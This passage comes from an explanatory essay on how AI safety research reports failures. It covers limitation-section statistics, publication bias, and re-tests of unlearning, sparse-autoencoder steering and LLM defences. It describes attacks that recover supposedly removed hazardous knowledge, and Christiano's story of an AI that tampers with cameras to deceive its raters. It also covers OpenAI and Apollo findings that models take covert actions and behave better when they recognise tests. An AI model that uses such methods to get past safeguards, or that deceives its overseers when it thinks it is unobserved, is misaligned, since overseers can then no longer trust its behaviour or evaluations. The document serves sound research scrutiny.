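When the statement right after a limitation isn't another limitation, it describes future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the shuffled papers. It explains why the limitation was reasonable or unavoidable 19.7% of the time, compared with 17.0% in the shuffled papers. The team calls this pattern the "soft landing".

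They call the other pattern the "preemptive buffer", where authors mention strong results just before a limitation. Of the non-limitation statements directly before a limitation, 17.5% are about strong results, compared with 11.8% in the shuffled papers. Directly after a limitation, the share is 4.5%. The pattern is strongest when the limitation is underperformance. Of all statements directly before an underperformance limitation, including other limitations, 23.3% are about strong results, compared with 9.1% in the shuffled papers.

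Some of this is probably spin, but random order is a weak comparison because nobody writes in random order. Many authors open a section by summarising what they achieved and close it with what they plan to do next, which would produce both patterns even if nobody was trying to soften anything. Putting strong results before an underperformance statement may also be good reporting, since "Our method wins on four datasets but loses on the fifth" is more informative than its second half alone. The team says the order of statements can't establish what authors intended.

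In 2025, 90 papers (1.4%) had a limitations section that contained no stated limitation, though they still count towards the 100%. In the ones the team read, the limitation appeared only as a proposal for future work. For instance, the authors might write that other languages remain to be explored without saying that they had tested only one.

When researchers admit that their evaluation or annotation was subjective, they describe something they did about it in the next statement 23.4% of the time, about twice the 11.0% rate in shuffled data.

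### Ten alignment papers

The NLP figures may not apply to AI safety, where one might expect researchers to look harder for failures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave in ways compatible with human values. Four of the papers are about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

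| What the paper contains | Papers (of 10) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Worst-case or adversarial testing | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 | 0.0–27.8% |

The intervals are wide because the sample has only ten papers. Navaie did all the coding alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have given the same scores. This matters more than usual because the paper also proposes a code of research practice, and low scores strengthen the case for it. Navaie acknowledges all of this, treats the figures as indicative only, and is working on a larger sample of at least 30 papers with two coders.

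Even so, the gap between the first and fourth rows is probably real, because nine papers discuss limitations, one reports completely, and the two intervals don't overlap. Navaie describes the first criterion as a deliberately low bar. A paper can meet it with a thoughtful paragraph about possible failures, without reporting all the failures that occurred.

Four of the ten papers did worst-case testing. Three of these are on red-teaming and one is on robustness, where adversarial testing is the topic of the paper. None of the six papers on human feedback or interpretability did any, so the 40% mostly reflects how many papers of each type Navaie picked. Zero out of six is more worrying, although with so few papers the true rate in those two areas could still be almost 40%.

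To meet the independent verification criterion, a paper has to cite an outside replication, audit or red-teaming study of its own central claim. Outsiders usually can't re-test a method until it is published, so most papers would score zero at publication even if re-tests were common. Authors could hire an outside red team before publication, but evidently none in the pilot did. The pilot didn't measure how often anyone checks the claims later.

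In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. The papers include OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* and those that introduced InstructGPT and Constitutional AI, two well-known methods for training a model to behave well. A second coder scored three of the eight papers. The two coders agreed on 83% of those 24 scores, and their weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.79. The agreement is good, but the sample is very small. Navaie chose the papers by hand for variety and presents the audit only as a demonstration that people can apply the scoring system.

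Every paper scored zero on full reporting and on structured accounting for uncertainty. The full-reporting score also covers conflicts of interest and arrangements for correcting errors, so a zero doesn't mean that the authors hid failures. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the paper's own table gives averages of 0.75 to 1.00 in three of the four groups. A score of 1 on verification means thorough internal checks with no outside ones, so the table is still compatible with the pilot.

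### Why authors hold back

While developing *REAL ML* (2022), a worksheet to help authors think through the limitations of their work, Smith, Amershi and colleagues interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers and six people from neighbouring fields, and surveyed four more researchers. More than half of the participants raised the fear that admitting limitations would get a paper rejected.

One participant said reviewers may reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many, and so kept the list short even when there were others to mention. Another usually included three or four, partly to avoid admitting too much to reviewers. A third explained that "you don't want to shoot yourself in the foot". These authors behave much like Milgrom's seller, who chooses which facts to report. Reviewers who see three or four limitations don't know how many the authors could have listed.

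Some authors leave out limitations because others do. One participant knew of limitations that could harm society but didn't disclose them, because other machine-learning papers don't discuss such effects. Several participants had played down limitations because reviewers like methods that work everywhere. Smith and colleagues cite similar findings from management research and biomedicine. Puhan and colleagues write that biomedical researchers believe openness beyond a certain level lowers their chances of acceptance, perhaps to zero.

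Researchers also omit limitations for reasons that aren't strategic. Junior researchers found it hard to recognise limitations, partly because few published papers discussed them. Two participants said their advisers had told them they were listing too many. Participants also disagreed about what a limitation is. Some thought all research has them, while others saw them as a sign of bad research, which makes listing them less appealing.

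One participant objected on principle to listing everything that researchers haven't tested, because speculative warnings can put people off something harmless for decades. This is fair, since a long list of untested conditions can scare readers away from a good method and obscure the one failure that somebody saw. But the objection doesn't justify leaving out observed failures.

The researchers recruited participants through social media and their own contacts, and they acknowledge that these people may be more open about limitations than most. If so, fear of rejection could be even more common in the field as a whole. On the other hand, the interviews took place before EMNLP required every paper to have a limitations section. This rule should remove some of the fear, because having the section is no longer a sign of weakness. But authors still decide what goes into it, so they have the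 same reason to choose something mild.

### Results that never become papers

Studies that never become papers have no limitations section, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects evidence that this often happens to studies with disappointing results. Fanelli looked at over 4,600 papers from many disciplines, published between 1990 and 2007, and found that the share reporting positive results was above 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Franco and colleagues followed up social-science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation and found that roughly two-thirds of those that found no effect had never been written up.

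A high share of positive results could also mean that researchers are good at guessing what will work. Scheel and colleagues tested this in psychology by comparing ordinary papers with Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish whatever the outcome. Results were positive in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

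The evidence closest to AI safety comes from McGreivy and Hakim, who reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Researchers claimed to beat traditional methods in 93% of the articles, but 79% of those claims (about 60 articles) relied on a comparison with a weak version of a traditional method. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. Their review covers only one small subfield, though, and Lee has no comparable figure for safety methods.

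Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, list several reasons why researchers leave negative results unpublished. Journals often reject them, they attract few citations, funders prefer positive results, and the time spent writing them up could go into a new project. They don't measure how much each reason matters, but all four probably apply to safety researchers too.

Suppose ten groups each develop a new output filter, and only the three with good results write a paper. All three papers may have honest and detailed limitations sections, but readers will still greatly overestimate how often such filters work. Anyone who bases their prior for a new method on how similar methods did, which is otherwise sensible, will also be too optimistic if they count only the published ones.

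### Failures nobody wrote down

Researchers might write "We only tested our filter in English" because they never thought about other languages, or because they planned a test in Hindi and ran out of money. Dishonest researchers could write the same sentence after testing the filter in Hindi, watching it fail, and dropping Hindi from the paper. A coder would label the sentence as limited scope in all three cases. Better coders or a better language model wouldn't help, because the text is identical.

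Thaeprasit and colleagues acknowledge that their findings describe what authors say, which may not be true. They also read only the limitations sections, so they would miss a full page of failure examples in the results. A clear rise in reported failures would be hard to interpret, because methods could have got worse, or authors could be searching harder or be more willing to publish what they found.

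Counting unreported failures requires a list of tests that doesn't depend on what the authors chose to publish. Franco and colleagues could count results that were never written up because they started with a set of funded experiments and checked what happened to each one. Most AI research has no such list. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams point out that AI conferences don't require researchers to register their experiments in advance. Without a register or access to the authors' own records, the main way to find out what a paper left out is to test the method again.

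## Independent re-tests of published methods

An *independent re-test* is a test of a published method by people who didn't develop it. Re-testers may try different cases, put in more effort or use more knowledge of the method, and they often do all three at once, which makes a drop in the score hard to interpret. If a filter stops 99% of attacks in the original paper and 10% in a re-test, the authors may have tested it badly, left out their worst results, or claimed something narrower than the re-test measured.

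Outsiders have regularly broken image-classifier defences from top conferences with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, cite Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) among the examples. They argue that researchers overlooked this lesson when they turned to language models, because most now test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack with little compute. They re-tested 12 language-model defences, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

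### The claim that dangerous knowledge is gone

Unlearning methods are supposed to remove knowledge from a model so that an attacker cannot recover it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover topics close to the dangerous ones so that they are safe to publish.

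The method, called CUT, lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues acknowledged that CUT removes too much, because the model lost knowledge of introductory virology along with the dangerous material.

Parts of this testing were careful. While writing the questions, the team set aside 122 that were too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. Scores on the private and public questions were similar both before and after unlearning, so the drop in scores wasn't limited to the published questions.

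The test against an adversary was much more limited. The team ran a standard automated attack on one biology question and one computer-security question. The attack extracted answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but had produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. Even if the team had chosen the questions at random, finding no failures in two would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. The paper's description of the experiment calls it qualitative, but its introduction says that unlearned knowledge "cannot be recovered by linear probing or adversarial attacks".

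The paper makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that customers who use a model through a company's servers, and see only its outputs, can't get at the dangerous knowledge. The second is that the knowledge is no longer in the model, so even a successful attack would find nothing. An outsider with a copy of the weights can refute the second claim without refuting the first.

### Getting the score back

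Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, re-tested RMU, an unlearning method they credit to the same paper. CUT and RMU may not be identical, so the right baseline is the 29.9% score they measured for RMU themselves. They also tested NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, and a model with ordinary refusal training on the same topics.

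The re-testers assumed much more access to the model than the original paper did. They could inspect and alter its internals, and they designed several of their five tests around how unlearning works. The table gives results for the 1,273 biology questions.

| Safety method | Score on the standard test | Highest score in the five re-tests | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | – |
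| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 101% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 51% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 81% |

With this many questions, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so RMU's 64.7% is practically the same as the unprotected model's score. NPO held up better, but a longer version of one of the tests restored the full score for all three methods. NPO also damaged the model's general knowledge more, leaving it with an MMLU score of 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU.

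One of the five tests failed on RMU. Reading answers directly from the model's internal activity gave only 31.8%, which agrees with what RMU's developers had reported about similar tests.

Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU was meant for a setting where attackers see only outputs. They defend the extra access because it shows whether the knowledge is still in the weights, and because powerful models are increasingly available for anyone to download. Under the rule that critics must keep to the threat model, most of their results don't refute the claim about customers, but they do refute the claim about removal, because a model can't recover its old score using knowledge it no longer has.

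One test came closer to the customer's situation because it changed only the model's input. It raised RMU's score to 53.9%, although the testers needed access to the model's internals to find an input that worked. According to Łucki and colleagues, the standard attack had failed against RMU partly because RMU adds noise that disrupts this kind of attack. The attack could therefore have failed even if the model still had the knowledge, so the original test was not a severe test of removal.

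Less evidence comes from people who kept to the original threat model. Łucki and colleagues write that Doshi and Stickland, who worked only with inputs and outputs, recovered "moderate amounts" of the unlearned knowledge, but later in the same paper they say those tests failed to elicit it. Either way, the method did better against attackers with the access it was designed for.

The original RMU paper, as Łucki and colleagues note, reported the method's main weakness, which is that further training could easily disable the protection. In their re-test, they found that very little training was enough, even on material unrelated to the dangerous topics. A reader of the original paper might reasonably have assumed that an attacker would have to teach the model everything again.

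A recovered score also doesn't mean the model is useful to an attacker. RMU makes a model produce gibberish when it detects a dangerous topic, and some of the re-tests restored the multiple-choice score but not readable answers. Others restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### Removed or only hidden

A few weeks later, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, published a re-test aimed directly at this question. They start with a definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world where it dates from 1949, and a model trained in that world. If an unlearning method really removes the date, nobody should be able to tell from the weights afterwards which world the model came from. In symbols,

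$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where *θ* is the trained model's weights, *U* is the unlearning method, *Y* is the correct answer, and *I* is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no information about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
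2. They apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. They retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and test it on the rest (157 questions).

Retraining on some of the facts shouldn't help with the others if the method removed them, but it may bring back all the answers if the method only taught the model not to give them.

They tried this with three methods, including RMU, on three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training. They compared each retrained model with the original model after the same retraining. Where unlearning had reduced the model's other knowledge by no more than 5%, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy. This ratio doesn't subtract guessing, so it makes recovery look slightly more complete than it was. For example, if the original scored 60%, guessing alone would reach 42% of the original's accuracy,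 and a ratio of 88% would mean that the unlearned model had recovered about 79% of the original's accuracy above guessing.

Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strengthened until the model's score on the knowledge it was supposed to keep dropped to 25%, retraining still brought back the unlearned historical dates.

Two checks make these results more convincing. To see whether retraining could teach the model the answers, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and ran the test on a model that had never seen them. It scored at most 31.2%. They also built a model they knew was hiding information. They taught it the invented birthdays in one half of its layers, then trained only the other half to suppress some of them. Its accuracy on those fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. This is the planted-flaw check that most red-teaming reports lack,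 and it shows that the test can find hidden knowledge.

The re-test also involved some selection, because the testers tried six training speeds and six stopping points for each method and reported the best result. This raises the scores a little. The 31.2% is the highest score they could get even with this selection, which gives some idea of how small the effect is.

Two of the three methods resisted retraining in one condition, where the model had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training before the method was used to remove them. For those two, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, so the recovered score was below 35%, hardly better than that of the model that had never seen the birthdays. The recovery rate for RMU, the third method, was still high.

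This exception matters because some benchmarks for unlearning work the same way. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which researchers make a model memorise facts about authors and then test whether an unlearning method can erase those facts. A method can do so and still fail to remove what the model learned in its original training, which is where the dangerous knowledge comes from. Deeb and Roger tried only one set of facts of this kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

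More recent work suggests that even tests like theirs can miss recoverable knowledge. *REBEL* (2026) reports that standard measures of forgetting, including some based on retraining, can substantially underestimate how much can be recovered. It also cites earlier work in which the model's most likely answer looked safe, but supposedly forgotten knowledge reappeared when testers drew several answers at random. Counting failures per attempt has the same problem when an attacker needs only one success.

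*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) notes that researchers have often tested unlearning methods separately, using different models, data and measures. It tests two families of methods under one common evaluation, then retests four of the methods with adversarial prompts and in several languages. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that results depend on what researchers try to remove, what they try to keep and how they test for recovery. They add that testing a model alone can't show that information has been removed from a larger system that also has memory, search tools and later updates.

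### Steering a model, or just asking it

Researchers who re-test interpretability methods usually ask whether a sophisticated tool does better than a simple one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a model's internal activity into thousands of *features*, only a few of which are active at any time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as baseball. Researchers train the SAE without specifying concepts in advance, and usually have a language model label the features afterwards.

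If a feature's label is right, turning up the feature should make the model talk about that concept. Researchers call turning up a feature in this way *steering*, and it could be a precise way to control a model. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as probes, credits Templeton and colleagues with the first use of SAE features for steering, in 2024.

Outsiders couldn't check early demonstrations against a score, because researchers had no common scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) supplied one in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two of Google's Gemma models, and used each method to steer the model towards each concept while it answered ordinary requests. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the request and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean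 of the three ratings, so an answer that scores zero on any one scores zero overall.

They also tested whether each method could *detect* a concept in a text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
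| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's own new method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, with labelled examples to choose the feature | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the model's internal activity on texts with the concept and on texts without it, then uses the difference between the averages. It beat SAEs at both tasks. At detection, SAEs also did worse than a program that only counts words, although counting words may be unusually effective here because a language model wrote the test texts.

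The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs because the other trained methods learned each concept from up to 144 labelled examples, while the SAE had only its automatic label. Wu and colleagues therefore tried using the examples to choose the best SAE feature for each concept. This closed most of the gap in detection but made steering slightly worse. They say poor labels are at least part of the reason for the SAE's low scores. They also had an interest in promoting their own new method, but this probably did not bias the main result, since prompting beat their method at steering and difference in means matched it at detection.

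Earlier papers on SAEs had reported that steering harder makes a model worse at following requests. *AxBench* compared steering with simply asking the model, and asking worked much better. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also published negative results on their own SAE work. SAEs may still be useful for other purposes, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* names two for which they seemed to be the best tool available: interpreting the models that score answers during training and preventing particular unwanted outputs.

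### A re-test of the re-test

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call their paper, *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of the *AxBench* result. They first tested 100 random SAE features with the existing labels and got scores largely consistent with the original ones. They then replaced the labels, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions by topic. They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag and kept up to 50 of the best matches.

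SAEs steered much better with these features and labels. *AxBench* had reported scores of about 0.6 for LoRA and less than 0.2 for SAEs on this model, and on several forums the SAEs now came close to that LoRA score. They were still not fully competitive with prompting.

Part of the improvement may come from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is simpler than many automatic labels. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier paper and didn't run LoRA on their own concepts, where it might also have done better. They argue that easier labels can't explain all of the improvement, because the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the rating for whether the concept appeared. Their argument seems right, but it doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA.

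They also say that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, while they chose one for each feature. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, so this probably doesn't explain the difference in results.

The two papers are compatible because they test different things. *AxBench* tests whether an SAE can steer a model towards a concept from a given list. The rebuttal searches for features that match a label well and tests whether those can steer. *AxBench* is more relevant to somebody who needs to control one particular behaviour, because they can't swap it for another that happens to have a good feature. The rebuttal is more relevant to the question of whether SAE features ever correspond to real causes inside a model. The rebuttal itself describes steering with features as controlled damage to the model that is less useful in a finished product.

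### Why the scores differ

Repeating the original test unchanged is a good first step in explaining why a re-test gave a different result. If the score matches the old one, the published number was probably right and the new test was harder. For example, Jørgensen and Hansen largely reproduced the low scores for SAEs, and RMU still scored close to guessing on the standard questions. Neither result suggests that anyone invented or cherry-picked the original number.

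Publishing only the best result from several similar test sets is also a poor explanation for very large gaps. It can make a 10% failure rate look like 2%. But if a defence fails 90% of the time on some kind of attack, the authors have practically no chance of seeing at most one failure in 50 independent cases, however many sets they try.

Selective reporting could still explain a large gap if the authors tried several *kinds* of attack and left out the one that worked. A re-test can't show whether they did.

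Weak original testing is easier to establish, because the evidence is often in the paper. A reader can see that two questions are too few, or that the authors ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to their defence. The authors aren't always at fault, since adaptive tests take a lot of work and the re-tester's attack may not have existed when the paper came out.

A re-test that uses a different threat model can produce a large gap from the original results, even when the original authors tested well and reported everything. Developers can fairly cite this difference in their defence if they stated their threat model at the time, as RMU's developers did. The defence is less convincing if they wrote that their method *removes* something and later say they meant only for customers without access to the weights. Deeb and Roger recommend that developers state whether their method is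 supposed to remove information or make it harder to reach, which would prevent much of this confusion.

Threat models can also hide selective reporting. Suppose authors find that their method fails against attackers who have the weights, so they limit their claim to attackers who don't. This is honest if they report the failure. If they leave it out, the paper contains no false statement, but readers will think nobody has tested the method against stronger attackers.

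### Making attacks more expensive

Defenders of a broken method can reply that it still helps if it slows attackers down, because many give up. Deeb and Roger concede in their limitations section that safety may require only that information be hard enough to access. Li and colleagues present unlearning as one of several protections, along with measures such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

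Many re-tests provide little information about how much effort it takes to break a defence. Nasr and colleagues assume attackers with a lot of computing power and state that they aren't studying how hard any particular defence is to break. A defence that fails against 90% of their attacks could therefore still stop most casual attackers. They also argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the way that encryption is if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. This is reasonable, but few developers of language-model defences would claim that their defences are that secure.

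The reply is much stronger if somebody has measured how much effort an attack takes. The original unlearning experiment measured this for only one attack, which took under 50 steps before unlearning and hadn't succeeded after 2,500 steps on the unlearned model. The relevant figure is the effort required by the easiest attack that works, and Łucki and colleagues found that recovery took surprisingly little. That effort can also fall sharply once somebody shares a working method, because later attackers only have to copy it.

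The extra work that unlearning creates for attackers should also be compared with what a simpler safeguard would achieve. Developers proposed unlearning because attackers can get around refusal training. In the five tests by Łucki and colleagues, attacks recovered 81% of the score lost to ordinary refusal training and all of the score lost to RMU. Anyone who defends RMU as an obstacle for attackers with the weights would need to explain why it is a better obstacle than the training it was supposed to improve on. The case for NPO is stronger because the same tests recovered only about half of what it had suppressed, but NPO also made the model less capable.

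### Which re-tests get published

Re-tests of safety methods are easier to publish when they break the method, so the published ones don't show that nearly every method fails. A paper that breaks a well-known method has a clear result. When an attempt fails, reviewers can't easily tell whether the method was strong or the attempt was weak.

Suppose outsiders try to break 40 methods and succeed with half. They publish all 20 successes, but only four of the 20 failed attempts. Readers see 24 re-tests, 83% of which report a broken method, when the true rate was 50%. There seems to be no good estimate of how many failed attempts go unpublished in AI safety. Researchers have much the same incentives to leave them unpublished as they do with other negative results, so the number is probably not small.

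Re-testers don't choose their targets at random either. Łucki and colleagues picked RMU because they considered it the most powerful method of its type, and they could download a finished RMU model. Wu and colleagues preferred models for which somebody had already released SAEs. Testing a method is much easier when its developers publish the code and the model, so the most open developers may have the most published failures, while a secretive developer with a worse method can easily have none. But famous methods may be stronger than average, in which case the re-tests would underestimate how often ordinary methods fail.

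Counting broken methods is therefore a poor way to judge the field. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) don't tally the studies for and against a conclusion. They also don't compare scores from tests whose rules differ in important ways, or give extra weight to a high attack success rate when the paper is unclear about how many attempts it took or who judged them.

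Re-tests that cover several methods or conditions are less vulnerable to this bias, because they publish failed attempts alongside successful ones. Such re-tests showed that NPO held up better than RMU, that reading RMU's internal activity recovered almost nothing, and that two unlearning methods passed the birthday test. Any one of those results might not have been published on its own. Choosing targets by a fixed rule, such as testing every unlearning method at one conference, would also help, as long as the testers publish their failed attempts.

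## Researchers who tested and reported failures in their own methods

Outsiders can usually test a method only after it is published, and often without the access its developers had. Some developers test their own methods and publish the failures. Their projects range from theoretical proposals to experimental versions of commercial models, and how much readers can check also varies widely.

### Failure stories

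Looking for a method's failures takes the least effort before anyone has built it. Paul Christiano, a theoretical alignment researcher, explains in *My research methodology* (2021) that he alternates between proposing a plausible algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. The failure he worries about is an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he can tell any believable story in which an algorithm leads to such an AI, he repairs or replaces the algorithm, even if he doesn't know how likely the story is.

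Christiano starts with an AI that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, and then picks the plan whose predicted video people rate highest. In his example of how this fails, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that tampers with the cameras without the raters noticing, and the fake video looks better than any real future would. He then considers giving the raters AI assistants to help them judge plans, a family of methods that includes iterated amplification, which he had helped develop. He argues that this could fail too, because some of the AI's knowledge, such as what is happening out of the cameras' view, might come from a learning process too complex to split into pieces that assistants could handle.

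In his third example, Christiano's first failure story turned out to be impossible. He was considering a method that searches for models of the world that humans can understand, and he imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. He then noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He replaced the atoms with a less detailed model that was still alien to humans, and concluded that the problem remained. More researchers should check their failure cases like this, since a badly designed test can make a good method look broken.

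Nobody has observed any of these failures, so they are reasons to doubt a method rather than failure cases. Readers can check each step of the reasoning, which they can't do with most experiments, but they may disagree about what is plausible. Christiano concedes that the problem is very imprecisely stated. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. Even if one were found, he would expect the case for it to rest only on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find such a story, and he thinks experiments could still reveal failures that nobody had anticipated.

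### A filter for fictional injuries

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, tried to build a filter that would almost never fail. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The filter had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The team treated each fictional injury the filter missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe, which even one failure could cause.

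The team used *adversarial training*, which means finding inputs that fool the filter and training it on them. Contractors wrote such inputs by hand, GPT-3 reworded them, and contractors then wrote more using software that sped up the search. Afterwards, the team measured how long contractors took to find a failure. It also ran the filter on about 100,000 ordinary continuations, 2,447 of which contained an injury.

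| Filter | Injuries missed in the ordinary test | Minutes per failure found, without the tool | Minutes per failure found, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 2 of 2,447 | 20 | 13 |
| After all three rounds | 2 of 2,447 | 44 | 26 |

The search for failures is unusually well documented. In the largest test, contractors didn't know which version of the filter they were attacking, and two other people checked whether each successful attempt described an injury. An appendix prints randomly selected attempts, so readers know the team didn't pick the mildest ones. The team also put its tool online.

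Finding a failure took about twice as long after the training, but with the tool it still took less than half an hour. The contractors were using the kinds of attack the filter had been trained on, so readers can't tell from these times how quickly an expert with a new kind of attack would succeed.

In the ordinary test, adversarial training made no visible difference. The filter missed two of 2,447 injurious continuations, a rate of 0.08%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.26%. The starting rate was already so low that the test could hardly have shown an improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half, the team would have needed roughly 57,000 injurious continuations, which would have meant labelling over two million continuations if injuries appeared at the same frequency. To achieve the low miss rate, the filter also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, though raters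 found the remaining text about as good as unfiltered text.

The paper's abstract presents this unchanged result as good news, since the filter had become harder to fool "without affecting in-distribution performance". Later in 2022, in the follow-up post *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood treated the same result as a disappointment. It had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training hadn't reduced the failure rate on random inputs or eliminated the most blatant failures. Redwood also judged the tone of its original announcement too positive for such weak results. It didn't rule out adversarial training, because better choices during training might have changed the outcome.

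Ziegler and colleagues had already written in the first paper that the training didn't eliminate failures, and they had reported the miss counts. The follow-up mainly changed the standard of comparison from a filter without adversarial training to the project's original goal. Authors can make that comparison in the first paper if they state what result they were hoping for before they started.

### A simpler tool did better

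Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and released a large collection of them in 2024. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), the team reported that the autoencoders performed worse than a much simpler tool at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike the ones used for training.

An ordinary probe, which reads the model's internal activity directly, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar messages. A probe limited to one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar messages, but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones.

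The team then looked for a fixable cause of the failure. One possible cause was that the SAEs had been trained on general text instead of conversations. Further training on chat data closed about half of the gap. Probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity than on the activity itself, which suggests that SAEs lose some of the relevant information.

The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research but kept SAEs as one of its tools. This makes the report more convincing, because researchers rarely move away from their own line of work over a result they don't believe. Outside tests add some support, since they also found that simple methods were better at detection. However, the experiment covers only one task, and the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. SAEs could still help researchers discover things nobody thought to look for, and readers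 can't see which other uses the team had tried internally.

### Training a model not to act covertly

If a method is meant to stop a model from hiding things, a successful test may only mean that the model now hides them better. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint project with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The two organisations measured *covert actions*, where a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

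The method was a form of deliberative alignment in which OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read written principles against deception and reason about them before acting. The testers then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately from the training environments.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
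| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer. In chats resembling those ordinary users have with ChatGPT, deception fell by only a little over half. OpenAI warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable and admits that it doesn't fully understand why deception in the chats fell less. A less candid company could have reported only the thirtyfold improvement.

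OpenAI's summary also discloses that "rare but serious failures remained". It doesn't count or describe them, but refers readers to the full paper and sample transcripts. The missing detail matters because an average rate counts a trivial omission and a serious deception equally. If most of the remaining 0.4% were serious, the improvement would be less reassuring than it looks.

The biggest problem is that models sometimes recognise tests. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that this might be an evaluation. Covert actions became more common when they removed the thought and rarer when they added it. Both anti-scheming training and ordinary training to improve capabilities made the models more likely to think they were being tested.

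Suppose, as an extreme example, that a model acts covertly in 26% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, testers see a rate of 13%. If training raises the share it recognises to 98.5%, they see 0.4%, even though the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed. The true effect is probably much less extreme, but recognition could account for part of the improvement.

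The edited-reasoning experiment is a good response to this problem because it tests the confound directly. But, as OpenAI acknowledges, it depends on the reasoning being a reasonably accurate record of how the model decides. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the experiment, since even Apollo had only rate-limited access to the models' hidden reasoning, and only during the project.

### Finding a planted objective

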